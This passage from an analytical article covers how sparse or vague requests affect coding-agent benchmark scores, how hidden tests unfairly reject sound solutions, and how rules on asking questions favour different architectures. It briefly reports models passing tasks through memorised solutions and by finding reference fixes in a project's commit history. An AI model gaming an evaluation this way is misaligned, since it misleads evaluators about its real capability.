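| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

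Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a drop of 9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the problem statement of a feature request, which already describes the desired behaviour. For example, "Add a `skip-checks` option" specifies the result, but the bug report "saves 4.125 as 4.12" leaves unclear whether the file should contain 4.13 or 4.125.

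Scores would probably fall less across the whole of SWE-bench. Every bug report in RealSWE originally stated the desired behaviour, but about a quarter of those in SWE-bench never did, so shortening them would remove less information. The realistic versions are also slightly sparser than real prompts, because they leave out the 12% of prompts that contain more information.

Six of the seven models took more steps on the realistic requests, which gave them less information, but only 1.8% more on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, went from 42.6 steps to 44.2. Kim and colleagues interpret the extra steps as an attempt to make up for the missing information.

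### Which missing details mattered

Four of the models also ran on requests from which Kim and colleagues removed one field at a time. Averaged over those models, the resolution rates were:

| Bug fixes | Rate | Feature requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 56.3% | Original text | 44.2% |
| All fields, rephrased | 56.3% | All fields, rephrased | 42.4% |
| Without other information | 54.5% | Without other information | 43.0% |
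| Also without environment | 55.1% | | |
| Also without reproduction steps | 54.4% | | |
| Also without desired behaviour | 46.4% | Also without motivation | 39.6% |

On bug fixes, removing the fields for other information, environment details and reproduction steps lowered scores by less than 2 points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant for each of the four models. The order of removal does not explain this drop, because when Kim and colleagues added the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other fields, the two DeepSeek models' scores rose by between 6.4 and 10.4 points every time.

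Reproduction steps helped little even when the prompt didn't state the desired behaviour. The published figures imply that adding them to a bare problem statement changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate by about −0.2 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about +2.3.

This may be true only of systems that can run commands. An agent in mini-SWE-agent can look up the Python version and write its own script to trigger the bug, so these fields could help a single model call more than they help the agent. However, the agent cannot look up the desired behaviour if only the user knows it.

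Removing the motivation from a request mattered less than removing the desired behaviour, and the evidence for an effect is weaker. It lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the loss was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues describe the average effect as distinguishable from zero because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 8.2 points, but their significance test for the same average gives p = 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

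Rephrasing requests without changing their information had no significant effect on any of the four models' scores, for either type of task. The average change was zero for bug fixes and −1.8 points for feature requests. The drop on feature requests is not negligible, since the same four models lost about 4.6 points in total on realistic feature requests. The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. DeepSeek V4 Pro's interval on feature requests, for example, runs from −8.8 to +3.6. The experiment rules out a large, consistent effect of casual phrasing on bug fixes, but not a modest one on feature requests. It also tested only one change of style, from issue prose to casual commands.

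In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reproduction steps by another method. They labelled every sentence in 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and estimated how each type of information was associated with success. Reproduction steps, which human developers traditionally value, helped agents less than sentences that pointed towards a repair. RealSWE has no separate field for a suggested repair, so the studies do not show whether one is worth more than a statement of the desired behaviour. Both studies used mini-SWE-agent, so they do not provide independent evidence about architectures.

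*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without a report and fix several in one run, provides evidence for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model resolved 19.2% of the bugs when it was given the exact line ranges that the reference fixes had changed, and 75.3% when it was given information from the original GitHub issues. A description of what was wrong helped this model far more than knowing where to look. However, the test removes the whole report, so it doesn't measure how much a strong model loses when a user omits one sentence.

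### The change in ranking

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place on the original requests to second on the realistic ones, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen3.7 Plus led MiMo V2.5 Pro by 1.0 point on the original requests (50.1 to 49.1) but trailed it by 0.5 on the realistic ones (43.5 to 44.0). The interaction effect is therefore 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 points in MiMo V2.5 Pro's favour.

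Kim and colleagues give this shift as 3.7 points and call it significant. The 1.5-point figure comes from resolution rates averaged over three runs, while the 3.7 comes from a statistical analysis that counts a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeed. If a model solves a task in two runs with the original request and in one with the realistic request, the average falls by a third of a task, but the two-out-of-three count falls by a whole task. The two-out-of-three rule can therefore enlarge small changes on borderline tasks, so 1.5 is the right figure to compare with the published resolution rates.

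The p-value of 0.040 is also less convincing than it looks. The seven models form 21 pairs, and Kim and colleagues tested one selected pair without correcting for the other 20. Even if realistic requests affected every model equally, about one pair would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The final half-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about a point for each model. Realistic requests may well have closed the gap between these two models, but there is little evidence that they reversed it.

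The gap between the best and worst models' scores narrowed from 19.8 points to 15.8. The models lost 13.6% of their original scores on average, and if every model had lost that percentage, the gap would still have narrowed to 17.1 points. The same percentage loss takes more points from a higher score, so a strong model that loses more points than a weak one is not necessarily worse at handling sparse requests.

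### Benchmarks that start from real requests

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) also rewrites existing tasks to resemble user requests. Kim and colleagues describe its method as applying patterns from real developer interactions to repository tasks, which changes several properties of a request at once. A change in score therefore cannot be traced to missing information alone.

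Other evaluators collect new tasks along with the requests people made. CursorBench, an internal benchmark from the company behind the Cursor code editor, uses coding sessions from the company's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median change required is 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two SWE-bench sets.

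In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded, links to some code and server logs, and asks the agent to fix it. The linked code is correct, but a fault in the tool that translates it into older JavaScript preserves the error from the first attempt. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two more tasks. In one, the entire request is a pasted error trace and the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong module, so the request is misleading rather than vague, and the task tests whether the model challenges the user's diagnosis.

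Rankings on CursorBench differ from those on public benchmarks. In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 73.8% to 68.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual but trailed it by 48.4% to 56.5% on CursorBench. The gap between the two models shifted by 13.6 points, far more than any gap in RealSWE. But the two benchmarks also differ in their projects, the size of the changes and the grading, which on CursorBench covers code quality and efficiency as well as correctness. Nobody has published scores for the CursorBench tasks with detailed requests, so it is unknown how much of the shift comes from the short requests.

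CursorBench may also favour Cursor's own model. The company trained Composer 2 with tools like those in its product, and CursorBench runs every model in that product's harness. Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, 61.3% to 58.2%, but trailed it on SWE-bench Multilingual, 73.7% to 75.8%. CursorBench's tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

The current version, CursorBench 4.0, adds longer tasks, including some that test whether a model understands the user's intent. Cursor's highest listed score is 57.8%, for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The same model scores 43.7% at low effort, so evaluators who compare models on short requests also have to report each model's effort setting. Public benchmarks are also moving toward shorter prompts. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's and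 come with the project's general rules for testing and style.

### What one harness cannot show

RealSWE holds the harness fixed, which is the right design for comparing requests and models, but it therefore cannot show whether sparse requests favour an agent with a planner, a team with a requirements analyst or a single model call. It also did not let agents ask questions, whereas Ambig-SWE tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it.

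Kim and colleagues tested seven models but not the strongest available, and they name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as omissions. Newer models have since replaced some of these. Among the seven, stronger models did not lose a smaller share of their scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, lost 15% of its original score, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 12%. Some of the tasks would be unfair to any model, since OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests enforce requirements that the prompt omits.

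*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reversed RealSWE's design by keeping each request as its author wrote it and varying the harness. It tested six models, including Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. On average, 31.5% of runs resolved the task. Runs in Claude Code averaged 32.8%, those in Codex 28.5% and those in OpenCode 33.0%, while the models' averages ranged from 22.3% to 46.6%.

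For every task, Zhou and colleagues also listed the requirements that the request left implicit, an average of 4.5 each. In one task, a user reports that a data-cleaning program strips spaces when importing tab-separated files, even with the option to strip them turned off. The user doesn't mention that imports of comma-separated files must keep working as before. The two kinds of import share code, so an agent that changes the shared part breaks comma-separated imports.

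A language model then read the record of each failed run and identified the earliest stage where it went wrong. Missed requirements were the most common cause of failure for most combinations of model and harness, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Planning errors accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding errors for 7.4% to 37.4%.

The method probably makes missed requirements look somewhat more important than they are. Understanding the request comes first, so a run that missed a requirement and also contained a coding error counts only as a missed requirement. The lists also come partly from the developers' finished code, so some entries may record a developer's choice that a competent reader of the request could reasonably have made differently. Two of the researchers reviewed every list, and the model's verdicts matched human ones in 46 of 50 sampled failures, but neither check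 removes either problem.

The most useful result for comparing architectures is a pair of harnesses that ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and got almost the same score:

| Harness | Resolved | Missed requirement | Coding or checking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40.5% | 26.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Code | 39.3% | 40.5% | 7.4% |

With these requests, an evaluator would rate the two harnesses equal. But a more detailed request can prevent a missed requirement more easily than a coding error, so Claude Code could gain more from extra detail. If stating the requirements turned half of the failures caused by missed requirements into successes, Claude Code would rise to about 60% and Codex to about 54%. The real gains could be smaller, because some of those runs would then fail at a later stage.

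The reason for the difference between the harnesses is unclear. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of a reference plan appeared in each run's record, and OpenCode scored lowest. Its runs identified 43.8% of the places to edit, against 79.7% for Claude Code, yet OpenCode had the highest average resolution rate. Some harnesses may lead a model to write down more of its reasoning, making it look as if it understood more.

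The prediction about Claude Code and Codex is easy to test, because the lists of implicit requirements already exist. An evaluator could add each task's list to its request, run both harnesses on the original and extended requests, and calculate the interaction effect from the four scores.

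## Grading answers to vague prompts

A vague request has several reasonable answers, but hidden tests usually accept only the one their author built. A system can therefore fail by misinterpreting the request, writing faulty code, or making a reasonable choice that differs from the author's. An evaluator who shortens the prompt but keeps the old tests cannot tell these failures apart.

### Two sound programs and one test

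Suppose two systems receive the semi-vague tracker prompt, which asks for a file but does not specify its name or format. Both happen to call the program `expenses.py` and use the commands `add` and `total`. The first program saves its records in `expenses.csv` and the second in `expenses.json`. Both formats are common for structured data. Both programs keep the records after a restart and print correct totals.

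One hidden test runs `add 4.13 food`, opens `expenses.csv` and looks for a row ending in `food,4.13`. The second program fails because that file doesn't exist. Another test runs `add` twice and then `total`, and both programs pass. If a task counts as solved only when every test passes, as in SWE-bench, the second program gets no credit.

Let s be the chance that a system writes a sound program, and m the chance that a sound program also matches the author's unstated choices. If unsound programs always fail, then

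pass rate = s × m.

The second factor shrinks quickly. With six independent choices and a 70% chance of matching each one, m is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. It can also differ between architectures. Suppose a team of agents writes sound programs 90% of the time but matches the author's choices in only 30% of them, because its designs are unusual. It scores 27%. A single model call that writes sound programs 70% of the time and matches in half of them scores 35%, so the benchmark ranks the less reliable system first. (These figures are invented.)

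*Position*, a 2026 paper on coding benchmarks from the software company Tessl, argues that grading against one reference solution is fair only if the task leaves the agent no real choice about how to implement it. The specific tracker prompt leaves almost no such choice, but the semi-vague one leaves enough that it needs a different grader.

### The screening of SWE-bench

SWE-bench has this problem because its hidden tests come from the pull request that resolved each issue (the code change a developer proposed and the project accepted). The developer wrote those tests to check that particular change, often after discussing details that the issue doesn't mention.

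OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The system could make the setting work or remove it. The hidden test instead requires a deprecation warning with fixed wording that names the versions in which the setting was deprecated and will be removed. The developers agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the system cannot see.

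To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two problems, an underspecified issue and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three rated it 2 or higher on either problem, or if it had other major faults.

| Result of the 2024 screening | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Issue underspecified | 38.3% |
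| Tests may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| Discarded for any reason | 68.3% |

Unfair tests were much more common than unclear issues. Many issues therefore described the problem clearly but had tests that required something extra, so a reviewer who read only the prompts would have missed many of the bad tasks.

About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score with the harnesses tested was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, which suggests that removing impossible tasks contributed to the gain.

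OpenAI acknowledged that the filter probably removed some good tasks. If three reviewers each independently flagged 10% of sound tasks by mistake, discarding every task with at least one flag would remove 27% of the sound ones (1 − 0.9³).

Even this strict filter let many unfair tasks through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name fails before any checks run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the prompt did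 not ask for. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the prompt describes only one of them.

The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty.

The audit also found that some models could pass tests whose requirements nobody should be able to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework in the task. For such a model, m depends partly on how well it has memorised the project. Vague versions of public tasks therefore favour models trained on the original code, and a low-detail score may reflect memory as much as understanding.

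OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers had added detail to the prompts to try to fix the mismatch.

### What SWE-bench Pro adds to its prompts

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives the system a problem statement that reads like a GitHub issue, along with the requirements and interface details mentioned earlier. The people who wrote the requirements could consult the tests and the reference solution, so the requirements state the behaviour that the tests check.

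Their example comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The problem statement asks the developers to fetch book data from Google Books when Amazon has none. The eight requirements then add details such as the name of a new function (`stage_from_google_books`), the file it belongs in, the exact web address pattern to call and the two settings that must be on before the system may use Google Books. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a page for a competing benchmark, counts 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols in this prompt.

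The lists contain names taken from the finished code, but a requester normally writes before that code exists. Deng and colleagues compare the lists to the specifications that engineers work from, and some companies do write requests in such detail. However, few of the developers' requests that Kim and colleagues collected for RealSWE contained more than a problem statement. Deng and colleagues say that their scores measure how well a model implements a change when given a lot of detail, and that a setting without the requirements could also be interesting.

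They tested that setting on two models, using the SWE-agent harness:

| Model | Full prompt | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their scores. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting sound solutions, but the experiment cannot separate those from solutions that were worse because the model knew less about the task. In RealSWE, Kim and colleagues also cut the requirements but kept the interface description, and scores fell by only 6.4 points on average. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that missing names caused much of the larger drop.

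GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 also shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, an interaction effect of 3.0 points. The grader probably caused this too, by pushing both scores towards zero.

The added detail did not make the tasks reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Some tests were too strict, some checked too little, and some prompts omitted requirements or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose prompt asks for one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a system that follows the instructions fails.

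The best score on these tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have gained at least 7.7 percentage points from broken tasks. By the agents' count, tests that check too little can explain at most 4.1 of those points. The rest may come from memorised solutions, lucky guesses, copying or errors in the audit. The Decoder reports that some models had found the correct solution in a project's commit history. An agent with tools can search that history if the benchmark leaves it in the container, but a single model call cannot, so this kind of leak favours agents.

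OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In its index of coding agents, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark of that kind. The change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and leaks as well as their graders, so the 11-point gain cannot be attributed to fairer tests alone.

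### TestJack's audit of DeepSWE

DeepSWE consists of 113 original tasks in five programming languages. Its makers wrote the tests by hand and meant them to accept any program with the requested behaviour. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) checked how well the prompts, tests and reference solutions match in DeepSWE and four other benchmarks.

TestJack examines solutions that have passed a benchmark's own tests. A language-model agent reads the prompt and writes new tests for requirements that a solution may have missed. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second agent then checks the test against the prompt. Across five benchmarks, 34.4% of the 4,487 passing solutions broke at least one requirement.

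A solution may also fail a new test because the prompt never made the requirement clear. To separate the two cases, Yao and colleagues treat the tested models as readers of the prompt. A model skips a requirement q if most of its passing solutions fail the new test for q. Then

ρ(q) = models that skip q ÷ models with at least one passing solution.

If the prompt states the requirement, a solution that misses it is at fault, however many models miss it. If the prompt doesn't state it and ρ(q) is at most ½, the solution is still at fault, because at least half the models worked the requirement out unaided. If ρ(q) is above ½, the fault lies with the prompt, which counts as underspecified.

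For example, the semi-vague tracker prompt doesn't mention a header row. If four of five models write one and the reference solution doesn't, ρ is 0.8 and the prompt is at fault. If only one of the five doesn't print totals with two decimals, ρ is 0.2 and that model's solution is at fault.

By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts (25.7%) are underspecified. One of them concerns Textual, a Python library for building programs that run in a terminal. The task is to stop a log display from jumping to the newest entry after the user has scrolled away from it. The prompt introduces a flag called `is_following_end` but doesn't define it. The flag could mean that the display is at the end of the log, or that it is at the end and will scroll automatically when new entries arrive. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off.

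The reference solution uses the second meaning, and all 30 passing solutions that TestJack examined use the first. When automatic scrolling is off and the log is empty, the flag is false in the reference solution and true in the other 30. DeepSWE's tests check the flag's initial value only with automatic scrolling on, so every solution passes. Yao and colleagues point out that one sentence in the prompt would settle the meaning.

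The figure of 29 therefore counts prompts with a gap that the official tests don't test, not tasks on which DeepSWE fails sound solutions. TestJack excludes cases, such as the JSON tracker, in which the official tests check for something the prompt doesn't require. But each gap would cause unfair failures if someone made the tests stricter by copying more of the reference solution's behaviour. A cheaper version of TestJack shows this danger. It runs the tests written for one solution on all the others, and only 49.2% of the solutions it rejected also failed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts.

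The rule can also wrongly attribute a failure to the prompt. Models may identify a requirement but skip it because training rarely rewards behaviour that no test checks, or they may all misread a clear sentence in the same way. Richter and Papadakis saw models agree on wrong readings of short programming tasks. The result also depends on which systems take part. If most of them are similar agents, their usual reading determines what counts as obvious, and a team with a requirements analyst that reads the prompt differently will look wrong. An evaluator comparing architectures can calculate ρ separately for each one and examine any requirement for which the results differ.

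### Five ways to grade, and which systems they help

An evaluator can leave a prompt vague and instead change the tests, the standard or the set of tasks. The table applies each remedy to the tracker that saved its records as JSON. The last column is an inference from how the architectures work, because none of these audits compared architectures under different graders.

| Remedy | Grade for the JSON tracker | Architecture it may help |
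|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour only | Passes if `total` is right after `add` | Agents that can run their programs |
| Several accepted readings | Passes if JSON is on the list | Architectures whose solutions helped to make the list |
| Rubric | Credit for each feature the judge finds | Teams that produce long documents |
| One standard for every prompt version | Depends on how much the standard includes | Single calls, if the standard is short |
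| Removal of unguessable tasks | No grade, because the task is dropped | Agents that can find details in files |

**Behavioural tests** check what a program does and ignore how it stores or organises its data. *Position* suggests testing general properties, such as whether a total equals the sum of its parts, or comparing a program's output with that of several alternative implementations. The tests still need a way to operate the program. For the tracker, the evaluator could supply the names of the file and the two commands separately, as a fixed interface, and leave everything else open.

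Lenient tests, however, let more faults through. TestJack found broken requirements in 43.5% of DeepSWE's passing solutions but in 7.6% of those on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's tasks are larger and the solutions came from a different mix of models, so its more lenient tests explain only part of the gap.

In some benchmarks of this kind, a running program replaces the missing specification. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026. An agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Four leading agents spent 23–34% of their actions trying out the original. The grading doesn't penalise unusual designs, but a single model call would have only the documentation to work from, so the format strongly favours agents with tools.

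Snorkel AI has a validation agent write behavioural tests to fit each submitted solution, following recipes from experts. This allows short, natural requests that don't specify a fixed interface, but one system may get easier tests than another. Evaluators can check for this by running the tests written for each solution on the others, after adjusting for differences in names and formats.

An evaluator can list several acceptable readings of a vague prompt and pass any program that follows one of them consistently. For example, a tracker may round exact halves up or to the nearest even digit, but it should use the same rule when saving and when printing totals. Three file formats, two rounding rules and two date styles make 12 combinations, but with a small converter for each choice, the grader needs seven converters instead of 12 complete test suites. For benchmarks that keep a single reference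 solution, *Position* recommends the simpler step of declaring which of that solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental.

Any list of acceptable answers will miss some reasonable ones. If the evaluator builds the list from programs that single agents wrote, it is more likely to miss a team's less conventional design. To reduce this bias, the evaluator can collect trial solutions from every architecture and have someone who doesn't know their source decide which are acceptable.

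**Rubrics.** A person or a language model can also grade a solution against a list of criteria, such as whether the user can correct a mistaken entry. This is the only remedy here that can work for the fully vague tracker prompt, which one system may answer with a spreadsheet and another with a web page. OpenAI uses trained human reviewers for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and calls the approach resource-intensive.

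Model judges cost less but are less consistent. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, report that scores on one benchmark varied by up to 2% when the same model judged the same answers again, so a lead of a point or two between architectures could come from the judge. Zhou and Shbita recommend fixed rules for anything a program can decide, such as whether a file is valid, and model judges only for narrow criteria. Fixed rules alone can give credit to useless answers. On a benchmark that mainly checks formatting, a fake model that always gave the same meaningless string of letters scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model.

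A rubric can reward a team of agents for the documents it produces. The team may deliver a requirements analysis, a design document and a user guide along with the program. If the guide says that the tracker rejects negative amounts, a judge may give credit for that behaviour without testing it. In Donato and colleagues' study, model judges found most of the expected behaviours in the team's code even though most of its classes did not compile. To limit this effect, the evaluator can hide the other documents from the judge, have it run the program, and score documentation separately. Zhou and Shbita also advise against relying on a combined score. In their diagram-writing task, a change to the prompt raised one model's score for logic from 67.7 to 80.6 while its combined score fell. With a combined score, the weight given to documentation could decide whether the team or the single agent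 wins.

Scores for different versions of a prompt are comparable only if the evaluator grades them all by the same standard. If the evaluator grades the specific tracker prompt on 14 requirements and the vague one on a single requirement, the difference between the scores doesn't measure the effect of the missing detail. As described earlier, though, grading every version on the full list penalises sensible guesses, and grading by Barbour's simplest-request standard ignores extra instructions. Barbour's standard most benefits a single call that writes a plain, working script, because a team's extra analysis receives no credit.

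Two scores keep more information than one. The first covers the features that every version of the prompt states or clearly implies, and the second covers the remaining requirements. If an architecture does well on the first and badly on the second under a vague prompt, it understood the request but chose different details. If it does badly on both, the prompt's wording is less likely to be the cause.

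**Removing unguessable tasks** is simple to explain, but the 2024 screening discarded more than two thirds of the tasks and still missed many faults. Some removal is hard to avoid, because a task version that no system ever passes, like those in AM-Bench that withhold constraints, cannot distinguish between architectures. But if an evaluator removes every task with a missing detail that systems cannot recover, the benchmark no longer includes the requests for which a system most needs to consult the user.

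Whether a detail is guessable also depends on the system. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to each project's files so they could tell real gaps from ambiguities that nearby code resolves. A task that passes this check may still omit details that a single model call cannot guess without those files.

The removed tasks can still be useful if the evaluator publishes them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes publishing every leaderboard with its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. If a team of agents leads on the full set but trails on the cleaner one, its lead came from tasks flagged as faulty in the audit, and readers can examine those tasks before crediting the architecture.

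## Deciding whether a system may ask for missing information

An evaluator can let systems ask about details they can't guess, instead of removing the tasks that have them. The rules can forbid questions, allow a limited number that a simulated user answers, or allow as many as the system wants. Each rule rewards different abilities on the same vague prompt.

| Rule | What helps on the vague tracker prompt | Architectures it may favour |
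|---|---|---|
| No questions | Finding details in the folder and guessing what the test author chose | Agents with tools if the folder holds the details, otherwise systems that make conventional choices |
| Limited questions | Noticing what is missing and asking first about what matters most | Systems with a role or step that checks for gaps |
| Unlimited questions | Asking about everything and keeping track of the answers | Teams with a requirements analyst, and agents that work through a checklist |

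The last column is mostly inference, and the evidence is strongest for limited questions. A single model call doesn't fit either rule that allows questions, because it produces only one reply. If that reply is a question, there is no program to grade. The evaluator can add a second call that receives the answer, but the system is then a short chain of calls, and the published results should describe it that way.

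### A team and a single agent that can both ask

The most direct comparison of architectures comes from Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, who used a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the issues. In their team, one agent watches the record of the work for signs of missing information, and another explores the project and edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the team resolved 69.4% of tasks and a single agent 61.2%. A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), lists further results:

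| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced issue, no questions | 54.8% | Not listed |
| Reduced issue, single agent can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Reduced issue, team can ask | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

The team with Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on 68.8% of tasks. The published percentages imply that it solved 227 of those 344 tasks, compared with 153 in the run without questions. On the 156 tasks where it did not ask, it solved 120, compared with 121 in the run without questions. Almost all of the gain therefore came from tasks where the team asked questions.

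The two architectures also asked at different times. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the run, when it had probably already settled on an approach. The team asked 41.8% early and 43.4% in the middle.

These results suggest that allowing questions favours a team with a role for spotting gaps, but they don't measure the interaction effect. Measuring it would also require the team's scores on the full issues and with questions switched off, and the blog post lists neither. Some of the team's 8.2-point lead could come from a second agent reviewing the work, whether or not that agent asks questions.

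*CONTRA* (2026), which introduces a rival method for choosing questions, reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary ones. It compares several methods on ClarifyCodeBench, each limited to five questions. *CONTRA*'s own method did best with all four models tested, on a measure that rewards asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, but its developers ran the comparison. The tasks were also short programming problems, where an agent has little to explore before it asks, so the advantage of Edwards and Schuster's method may depend on large projects where an agent discovers gaps as it works.

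### Ambig-SWE's three settings

The lead researcher of *Asking What Matters* had earlier studied questions on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran six models in OpenHands under three settings:

- In the full setting, the model receives the original issue and hints from the developers' discussion, and cannot ask questions.
- In the hidden setting, it receives only a short summary of the issue and cannot ask questions.
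- In the interaction setting, it receives the summary and can question a simulated user.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to leave out enough detail that a coding agent could not solve the issue. It also played the user, with access to the full issue, the hints and the names of the files to change. In that role, it was instructed to answer as the person who reported the problem, keep its replies short and say "I don't have that information" if it was unsure or the question was unrelated.

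The researchers told the coding model in its prompt that the user had withheld details, and required it to ask for them in at most three messages. Without this instruction, the models almost never asked. Even with it, Qwen 3 Coder tended to skip the questions, so the researchers added a separate step in which it could only ask questions.

Each resolution rate below is a weighted average of two published rates, one for tasks where the model learned which files to change and one for the other tasks.

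| Model | Resolved in the interaction setting | Relative to its full-setting score | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.6% | 89% | 4.03 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 54.9% | Not stated | 6.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.9% | Up to 80% | 3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27.8% | Up to 80% | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.3% | 59% | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 54% | 2.61 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 46% and 41.8% for the two strongest models, which do not match these figures. The relative scores imply that in the full setting Claude Sonnet 4 resolved about 69% of tasks, DeepSeek-V2 about 12% and Llama about 9%. In the interaction setting, all six models scored significantly higher than in the hidden setting and significantly lower than in the full setting.

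The paper's headline result is that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%". This is the relative gain over the hidden setting for the model that gained most:

(interaction score − hidden score) ÷ hidden score = 0.74

The 74% gain from asking questions is relative, so a model that resolved 20% of the summarised issues without questions would resolve about 35% by asking them. It does not mean that questions added 74 percentage points or recovered 74% of the lost performance. No model resolved more than 61.6% of tasks in the interaction setting, so a 74% gain amounts to at most about 26 percentage points.

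The gain from asking is probably larger than most users would see. Real vague issues in SWE-bench contain more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault than the summaries, so a system has less to gain by asking. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder also had up to 100 steps per task, while the other models had up to 30. Because of the cost, Claude Sonnet 4's hidden-setting score comes from only 100 tasks.

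The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the project first and then asked about what they could not find. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details that were in the code. This matters when comparing architectures because a single model call cannot explore the project before asking, so it may use up its questions on details that an agent can find by reading the code.

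### Recognising that something is missing

An order to ask removes part of the difficulty, because the system no longer has to notice the gap. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models either the full issue or the summary at random and made questions optional. A correct decision was to ask about the summary or not to ask about the full issue. Three versions of the prompt encouraged questions to different degrees:

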